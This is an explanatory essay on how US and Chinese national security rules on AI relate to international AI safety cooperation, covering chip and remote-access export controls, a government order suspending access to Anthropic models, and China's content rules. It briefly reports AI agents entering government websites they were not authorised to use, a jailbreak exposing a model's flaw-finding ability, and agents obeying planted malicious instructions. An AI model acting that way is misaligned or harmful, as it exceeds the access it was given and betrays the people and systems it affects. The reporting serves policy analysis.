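# National security rules on AI and international AI safety cooperation: can they coexist, and can one replace the other?

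## What does it mean for security rules to coexist with AI safety cooperation, or to replace it?

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, the same day Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. At the meeting, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

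The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both regulate it largely for reasons of national security. The United States tries to keep China from getting the most advanced chips, while China's rules focus on social stability and what AI systems tell the public. The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk to each other about AI's dangers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that many experts want more international cooperation on AI safety, while others suspect it would endanger national security. It is also possible that each country's own rules will make cooperation unnecessary. To judge any of these views, we need to know what "security", "safety" and "cooperation" mean, and officials use all three words loosely.

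### Security and safety

A national security motive is a government's aim of protecting its own state, territory, political order or military position. AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm to anyone, in any country, through accident, misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Often the difference has no practical effect. Suppose a terrorist group asks an AI model for help in making a pathogen. An American rule that obliges developers to block such requests protects Americans, which is reason enough for Washington to write it, and since diseases cross borders it protects people in China too. The aims part when a rule changes who is ahead without changing how carefully anyone works. If Washington denies Chinese companies a shipment of chips, those companies may fall behind, but an American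 laboratory's next model is as likely to cause an accident as it was the day before. (Some people argue that a longer lead gives the leader time to be careful. That is a claim about how leaders behave, and it needs evidence of its own.)

Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. They took official American, Chinese and European texts from 2023 to 2025 and calculated which words appear together more often than chance would predict, on a scale where zero means no association and one means the words always occur together. In the American texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), which are engineering terms. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated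 with "stability" (0.24) and "testing" (0.23). Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments are using the same words to regulate different things, and that coordination fails because they have no shared object to coordinate on.

The first half of that conclusion seems right, but word counts are indirect evidence of what regulators do, and the American texts include Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The data don't fully support the second half. Testing is almost as close to *anquan* as stability is, so the Chinese idea includes much that an American engineer would recognise. And two governments can agree to call each other about a runaway AI system without agreeing on everything "safety" covers.

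### Three kinds of rule

The motives behind a rule are hard to observe, and most officials have several at once. Its effects are easier to establish, so it makes sense to sort rules by effect.

An access restriction, such as the November 2026 chip rule, keeps a rival from getting chips, computing power, models or knowledge. A safeguard, such as compulsory testing, a security standard or a duty to report incidents, makes a country's own AI systems less likely to cause harm. An information control limits what an AI system may say or spread, to protect political or social order. Guo and Zhang found that the most influential terms in the Chinese texts, measured by their links to other well-connected terms, were "generated content" and "labelling", which suggests that such controls are prominent in Beijing's approach.

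One law can contain both access restrictions and safeguards. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented it as a national security measure that restricted access through controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models (the trained parameters that a developer keeps to itself). But the rule also offered access to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, and to that extent it worked as a safeguard. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned how well the combination would have worked. The November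 2026 rule then repealed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The distinction matters because each kind of rule affects a rival differently. An access restriction deliberately puts the rival at a disadvantage, and the rival can be expected to object, as China's foreign and commerce ministries did in November. A safeguard does the rival no harm and may protect it from an accident. Information controls mostly concern a government's own public, and they affect cooperation mainly when negotiators have to agree on which "safety" problems to discuss.

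### Securitisation

Securitisation theory, from the field of international relations, offers a general explanation of why governments treat so much AI policy as a security matter. Its founding book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the state, in order to justify exceptional measures. This requires a speaker with authority, an object under threat and an audience that accepts the claim. If a president persuades a legislature that a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival, and the legislature then approves trade controls that it would normally refuse, the president has securitised AI.

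In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argues that saying "security" is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver therefore warns that those in power can use the label to gain control of an issue, and that the label carries an image of threat and defence that does not suit every problem. The second warning applies with some force to AI, because defence against a threat implies an adversary, and an accident in one's own laboratory does not involve one.

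Security measures can also lead to escalation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the classic case, the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether the move is defensive or offensive, so they take their own precautions, and all of them end up less secure.

Some writers would keep the urgency of security language but apply it to protecting humanity rather than the nation. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats advanced AI as a contest between nations. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to it, borrows a distinction from the political scientist Nathan Sears between national securitisation, which defends the nation by force and deterrence, and "humanity macrosecuritization", which defends everyone and favours mutual restraint. Sears argued that the national version repeatedly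 prevailed in the twentieth century, and that this was why states failed to eliminate plausible threats to human existence. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* instead recommends less security language altogether, arguing that managing risks leads to more cooperative policy than identifying threats.

Wæver says a security problem is whatever the elites declare it to be, so we cannot use his theory to judge whether a given threat is real. Nor does the theory imply that rivals stop cooperating once an issue becomes a matter of national security, though cooperation probably becomes harder. Nuclear weapons were thoroughly securitised, yet in the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices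 were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

### Why a self-interested state buys too little safety

The case for cooperation rests largely on externalities, costs that fall on someone other than the decision-maker. A state that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing an accident that would also harm others.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries, A and B, each have one leading AI laboratory. Without precautions, each laboratory has a 10% chance of a serious accident over the next decade, and an accident at either laboratory would cost each country $100 billion.

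Suppose basic testing costs a country $4 billion and cuts the chance of an accident at its own laboratory from 10% to 4%. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage at home, the testing saves the country an expected $6 billion, so even a government that cares only about its own country would pay for it. Thorough testing costs another $4 billion and cuts the chance from 4% to 1%. The expected saving at home is then only $3 billion, so the government declines. But thorough testing would also save the other country an expected $3 billion. The total benefit would be $6 billion, so the refusal leaves the world an expected $2 billion worse off.

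The table gives each country's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with a world in which both stop at basic testing.

| Who pays for thorough testing | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −1 | +3 |
| Only B | +3 | −1 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

Both governments gain from an agreement to test thoroughly, but each would gain even more by breaking it while the other kept it. Such an agreement therefore needs verification, a way for each government to check that the other is complying.

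This argument would not apply if an accident harmed only the country where it happened, because private and common interests would then coincide. If an accident cost each country $1 trillion, thorough testing would save $30 billion at home, and each government would pay for it without being asked. The externality therefore does the least damage when a disaster would be enormous for the country that causes it, provided that its officials believe the odds. Even then, A's spending would not reduce the risk from the laboratory in B.

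Harm from AI systems already crosses borders. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, mentions that agents (programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision) built by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages.

### Levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a friendly meeting to an inspection regime. Bucknall and colleagues divide it into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. An example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed their intentions for the safe use of AI, while a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes is collaboration. A finer scale is useful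 for relations between Washington and Beijing, ranging from the least demanding forms of cooperation to the most binding.

Talks are the weakest form of cooperation. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Talks can produce declarations, such as the November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a declaration gives neither side a way to check whether the other complies. A declaration may not even be written down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

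Incident notices require more, since a government must tell its rival that something has gone wrong. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such notices. According to Veja, the two sides still had to settle the details at the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Shared tests require still more. Experts from both countries would examine AI systems by a common method, or at least compare results, and each side would have to consider what the other might learn.

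At the highest level of cooperation, both parties accept limits on what they build or how they build it, and each can verify that the other complies. The precedents come mostly from arms control. In the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet specialists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies such agreements for lessons about AI, describes proposals for international institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance and detect unauthorised development. The United States and China have no agreement of this kind on AI.

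In the invented example above, only the top level reliably gets both countries to pay for thorough testing. The lower levels can still help, for instance if an incident notice lets B contain an accident that began in A, or if years of talks make a later agreement possible.

### The two tests

Coexistence means that the US and Chinese governments agree to cooperate on AI safety and keep to that agreement while both sides' security rules stay in force. It fails if Beijing suspends an incident channel in response to a new chip rule, or if Washington has to drop the rule to get the channel. It also fails if the channel exists but nobody uses it when an accident happens. Any claim of coexistence should specify the level of cooperation, since security rules might coexist with talks but not with inspections.

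Substitution means that national security rules alone would lower the world's AI risk about as much as cooperation would. Testing this claim requires comparing the risk that remains when each country relies only on its own rules with the risk that remains when countries also cooperate.

Security rules that can coexist with cooperation cannot necessarily replace it. Suppose that A and B in the example keep their export controls, require basic testing at home and send their presidents to a summit every autumn. The rules and the talks coexist, but each laboratory still has a 4% chance of an accident, which a verified agreement would have cut to 1%. If chip controls instead wrecked every attempt at cooperation, governments would have to choose between the two, but the controls would be no better at preventing accidents.

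The two tests also require different evidence. The evidence on coexistence is the diplomatic record, which is still short. Substitution has to be judged risk by risk. A rule that stops a terrorist from misusing an American model may work well without China's help, but American safeguards don't apply inside a Chinese laboratory.

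## What do American security rules on AI protect against, and why does Washington frame them that way?

Most legally binding federal AI rules in the United States control who can obtain the technology. Federal measures meant to make American AI systems safer are mostly voluntary. Officials defend both approaches by arguing that a lead over China protects the country, so the government should slow China down and leave American companies free to move fast.

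### Chips

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS issued two rules restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors and supercomputer technology. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS's stated aim was to counter China's acquisition of items that could help it modernise its armed forces. The same processors can train a chatbot or run a weapons simulation, and a seller often can't tell which use the customer intends, so BIS restricted the chips themselves.

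The 2022 rules depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS switched to "performance density", which measures computing power against the size of the chip. It also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers routing chips through third parties.

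Anyone who wants to export a controlled chip to China has to ask BIS for a licence, which BIS used to refuse by default. In January 2026 it relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. It now decides these applications case by case, provided that the exporter meets several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers or make those customers wait longer. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

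These conditions protect American supply and try to keep the chips away from foreign armies. A Chinese laboratory that satisfies them can train any civilian model on H200s, whether or not it tests the model for safety.

### Rented computing power

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent computing time on them from data centres in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American chips as BIS tightened its controls. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies in this way might assist weapons programmes or military intelligence, but it didn't forbid the practice outright.

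Its decision that month not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule opened a second gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, said the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies no longer needed a licence to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. He thought they had probably bought them "at scale". The Commerce Department issued guidance against such sales in May 2026, but data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

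The rule of 16 November 2026, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", covers renting computing power. BIS wrote that it wants to stop certain foreign actors from using American-based computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (quoted in Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Under the main control, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips those companies can use. That is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard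 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule covers much smaller projects too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

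Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H200 chips to a firm in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing. BIS counts this as access for the Beijing company. An American supplier therefore has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the operator can't or won't identify them, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation. Splitting the chips between two connected sites doesn't avoid this, because BIS counts them together.

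The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review explains that a data centre operator needs BIS's permission to start renting them to restricted customers, even if it had no part in importing them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS made an exception for computing power used only in commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. It also imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

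BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It used to advise that renting out computing power falls outside export controls, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. BIS now says an existing control applied wherever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, which many of the companies involved will not have expected.

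When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the control on model weights and the special authorisation for data centres that met security conditions. That removed the part of the 2025 rule that worked as a safeguard, while the restriction on China's access has become tighter. Suppliers will learn much about who uses large amounts of computing power, but the new rule sets no safety standard for what those customers build.

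### Access to models

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to finished AI models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed.

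Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived on 12 June and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

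The letter didn't explain the threat in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 look for flaws in software. The company replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended prioritizing national security and said that some things matter more than revenue. Relations were already poor because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

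Legally, the order restricted access to the model by nationality. But if Anthropic understood the government's worry correctly, the problem was misuse, which a nationality rule does little to prevent. The order didn't cover American criminals, who could use a jailbreak just as well as foreign ones. It did require Anthropic's own foreign engineers to stop using the model.

American developers also complain about distillation, which export controls on chips can't prevent. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model weights never leave the rival's servers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent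 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Part of this complaint is commercial, since distillation lets a competitor save on research. Anthropic also argued that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards. That seems plausible, although a Chinese company could distil an American model and then add safeguards of its own.

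### Safeguards at home

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the main federal attempt at a binding safeguard. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception, so it covered loss of control as well as misuse. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A national security power can therefore support a safeguard as well as an access restriction.

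Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), his replacement order moved federal policy towards competitiveness and innovation, and Congress had still passed no binding AI law by early 2026.

The government kept its AI testing body but changed its purpose. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within the Commerce Department, tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden dangers, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but not loss of control.

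CAISI's study of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, combined safety testing with national competition. CAISI measured how often AI agents obeyed malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. Any company choosing a model, whether Chinese or American, would want to know that. But CAISI also measured how often the Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's claims, which has little to do with accidents.

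The most recent safeguard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each must also announce how it will introduce internal controls, and minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies aim to have independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

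According to the White House, these controls should monitor models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and make sure the models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The OpenAI agents' entry into Australian and American government websites fits that description quite well. Of the current federal measures, the accord comes closest to addressing loss of control. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break no law.

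### The argument for staying ahead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It recommends enforcing chip controls more strictly and removing regulations that hinder American developers. It also recommends research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, but does not require developers to use the results.

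The case for this approach is strongest in cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. If American companies have the best model, they can find and repair flaws in a bank's systems before a foreign government with a weaker model discovers them, whereas if China has the best model, its hackers may find them first. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

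The second part of the argument is that American rules don't bind Chinese laboratories. Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead, and Congress requires six months of testing before every release. The lead could shrink to two months. A few more rules like that might leave the world's most capable model in a Chinese laboratory, which American inspectors can't enter, so someone who cared only about safety could oppose the law. Chip controls slow Chinese laboratories instead. Trump gave a version of this reasoning in September, when he agreed with Xi to set up an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

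American officials don't claim that a lead removes every danger. In the same article, Bessent says the two countries should guard against shared risks and exchange good practices for testing models before release. He considers this compatible with competition.

The argument is much more useful for dealing with an enemy than for preventing an accident in an American laboratory. It also assumes that safety rules cause serious delay. Six months of compulsory testing would, but a duty to report accidents might take a few employees a few days. The argument therefore supports rejecting some safeguards, but gives Washington much weaker grounds for rejecting those that take little time.

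It is also hard to reconcile with selling H200s to China. BIS says the sales are limited, so China's computing capacity won't overtake America's. Lutnick gave another reason in July 2025, when the administration was preparing to allow sales of a weaker Nvidia chip: he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. On this view, it is easier to stay ahead of a rival that depends on American chips than one that makes its own. This approach hasn't worked very well so far. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

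### Why the rules take a security form

Officials also have practical reasons to treat AI as a matter of national security, as the January 2026 chip rule shows. Federal agencies normally have to announce a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before it takes effect. BIS skipped all three steps because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its rules from them. The chip rule was also exempt from Trump's order that agencies find ten old rules to remove for each new one, on the grounds that its main benefit was to national security. An administration that dislikes regulation can therefore still regulate quickly if it calls the subject security; the order to Anthropic, for example, took effect the day it arrived.

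Congress has not passed a general AI law, which makes it more attractive to frame AI rules as security measures. A president who wants to act on AI has to rely on an older statute, and the strongest ones concern trade and defence. Biden, for example, used the Defense Production Act.

Officials may still be sincere about the threat, but the national security label isn't always a reliable guide to their motives. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reviewed BIS's work in 2025 and the first half of 2026 and saw export controls increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

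The choice of law also affects which dangers receive attention. Export controls apply when goods, software or knowledge pass to a foreign country or a foreign person. If American engineers test a dangerous model on American computers, they export nothing, and BIS has no obvious reason to intervene. An accident in that laboratory could threaten national security, but the law that Washington uses most doesn't cover it.

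### Dissent within the United States

Some Americans, including Anthropic, want binding safety rules. Anthropic called for stronger federal oversight two days before it received the June order. In its statement on the order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The kind of rule Anthropic wants would apply to an unsafe model regardless of who was using it.

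California has gone further than Congress. Under a law signed in September 2025, the largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Trump objects to having different rules in each state, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Other critics accept the security argument but think the chip controls are too weak. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis called the H200 policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. Enforcement is difficult because an exporter has to certify that Chinese buyers won't use the chips for military or intelligence purposes, but has few ways of checking once they arrive. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule but wants Congress to act as well. He and two other committee chairmen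 asked for four bills to be added to the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubts about BIS's authority over rented computing power.

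Much of the industry has argued for looser controls. When BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia's vice president Ned Finkle said that it "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already common in gaming computers (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). Jason Oxman, head of a technology trade group, warned that the rule would break up global supply chains and discourage other countries from using American products. Both men represented companies that wanted to sell more, but their argument also concerns security, because the United States loses influence over how customers abroad use AI if they turn to Chinese suppliers.

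The administration has been divided. According to BIS's announcement of the November rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Bessent had openly differed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played down their differences after the summit.

The dispute over chip controls depends largely on how soon China can make good chips itself. If that takes many years, as Bessent believes, strict controls will hold China back for a long time. If it takes only two or three, American companies will lose their Chinese customers for little gain.

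### Which measures address accidents

The table sorts the main federal measures by their effect. "Accidents" here includes loss of control but not deliberate misuse.

| Measure | Kind | Whom it binds | Does it address accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from October 2022 | Access restriction | Exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment | No |
| Licensed H200 sales, January 2026 | Relaxed access restriction | Exporters, with conditions for Chinese buyers | No |
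| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Access restriction | Chip suppliers and data centre operators worldwide | No |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access restriction, apparently prompted by fear of misuse | Anthropic | No |
| Complaints about distillation | Demand for an access restriction | Nobody | Only indirectly, if copies lack safeguards |
| 2023 executive order, revoked January 2025 | Safeguard | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes, while in force |
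| CAISI testing | Safeguard | Nobody; developers volunteer | Partly; its main subjects are misuse and security flaws |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safeguard | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Yes, if the companies carry it out |

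## What do Chinese security rules on AI protect against, and why does Beijing frame them that way?

China's binding AI rules mostly govern the content that AI services provide to the Chinese public. Official documents also cover accidents and loss of control, but companies can largely treat those parts as advice. Until October 2026, Beijing did little to keep Chinese AI models from foreigners, whereas Washington has based most of its binding AI policy on export controls.

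### Overall national security

Xi Jinping introduced the "overall national security outlook" in 2014, and it still guides Chinese policy. It treats the economy, culture, technology and social order as matters of security alongside territory and the armed forces, so an official who calls a viral rumour a security problem is using the word in its normal Chinese sense. Political security comes first, which in practice means keeping the Communist Party in power. The concept also covers development, since the National Security Law of 2015 counts sustainable economic and social development among the things the state must protect.

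In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the concept to AI in an article for a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He wrote that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He worried most that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, AI-generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. For example, people might believe that Xi had made an announcement he never made, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times, as relayed by Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*.

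American officials would recognize Chen's other worries. He warned that AI makes attacks on critical infrastructure cheaper and helps foreign spies sift through data, and he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats. The New York Times contrasted his article with the American debate, which has focused on AI escaping human control. But an intelligence chief would naturally write about enemies, and other parts of the Chinese state do discuss loss of control.

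### Rules on what AI may say

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote the three sets of binding rules that Levy and Perl identify as the core of Chinese AI regulation. The first, from 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts or products a user sees. Companies must file these algorithms with the CAC and may not use them to manipulate opinion. The second, from 2023, covers "deep synthesis", or AI-made media, and requires companies to verify users' real names and label the content. The third, the Interim Measures for generative AI of August 2023, requires a security assessment before some services open to the public.

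The assessment applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Levy and Perl conclude that Chinese regulators classify risk mainly by how much a system can shape political discourse, while European regulators look more at harm to individual rights.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company gets a chatbot ready for launch. The company assembles documents showing that its training data complied with the rules, that its staff labelled the data properly and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. It then tests the model against 31 kinds of risk set out in a national standard of April 2025, including forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service. The model also has to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic virtues.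 If the company passes, it can register the model and open the service. The standard is formally only "recommended", but the paper treats both steps as conditions for release.

The reliability test in this process protects users whatever their politics, and American federal law requires nothing similar before a chatbot's release. But the tests don't cover the abilities that could cause a catastrophe. A draft from February 2024 told developers to watch for models that might copy themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, and Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on that draft. The Measures also apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can use a dangerous model internally without this assessment.

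The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a person. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes the draft that the CAC published in December 2025. The draft required companies to follow core socialist values and avoid content that endangered national security. It also required them to step in when a user showed extreme distress, remind users to take a break after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. A service needed a security assessment when it launched and again when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft therefore combined an information control with a safeguard against a harm unrelated to foreign adversaries.

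The Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025, legally ranks above all of these rules. It now provides for monitoring and assessing AI risks and supervising AI security, and it endorses using AI for cyber defence. These provisions are broad, and developers still depend on regulators and standards bodies for the actual tests. China has no general AI law, although the government has repeatedly indicated that it is drafting one.

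### Does the wording of official texts show the same priorities?

In their study of official vocabulary, Guo and Zhang expected each government to turn AI into a security matter through its existing institutions. Their texts included Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They scored how closely terms were associated by moving a 15-word window through each text and recording which terms appeared in it together. After removing most of the weak pairs, they drew a network for each jurisdiction and measured how many links each term had and how well connected its neighbours were.

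In the European texts, "high risk" had the most links, "conformity assessment" (the procedure for certifying a product) was the most influential term, and "safety" was closest to "health" (0.52 out of 1). Guo and Zhang infer that the EU governs AI as a product that needs a certificate. In the American texts, "risk" had the most links, and the influential terms were fields of use such as education, employment and finance, which suggests that each sector manages its own risks. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had the most links and connected technical terms such as "model" and "data" with "society" and "governance". Guo and Zhang conclude that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

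The evidence is much thinner for the United States than for Europe. "Robustness" and "reliability", the closest and second-closest words to "safety" in the American texts, each fall inside 15 windows. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once falls inside exactly 15, so the finding that American officials treat safety as an engineering property may rest on one use of each word. By the same arithmetic, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts and "health" about 65 times in the European ones. The published scores imply only about 2,000 windows for the American texts, against about 6,200 for the Chinese and 7,400 for the European.

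Guo and Zhang also exempted words such as "AI" and "safety" from the filter that removed weak pairs, which may partly explain why *anquan* came out as the hub. They acknowledge that policy texts can differ from enforcement and that their data stop in 2025. Their account of China is believable mainly because the binding rules also focus on content and stability.

### Loss of control and emergencies

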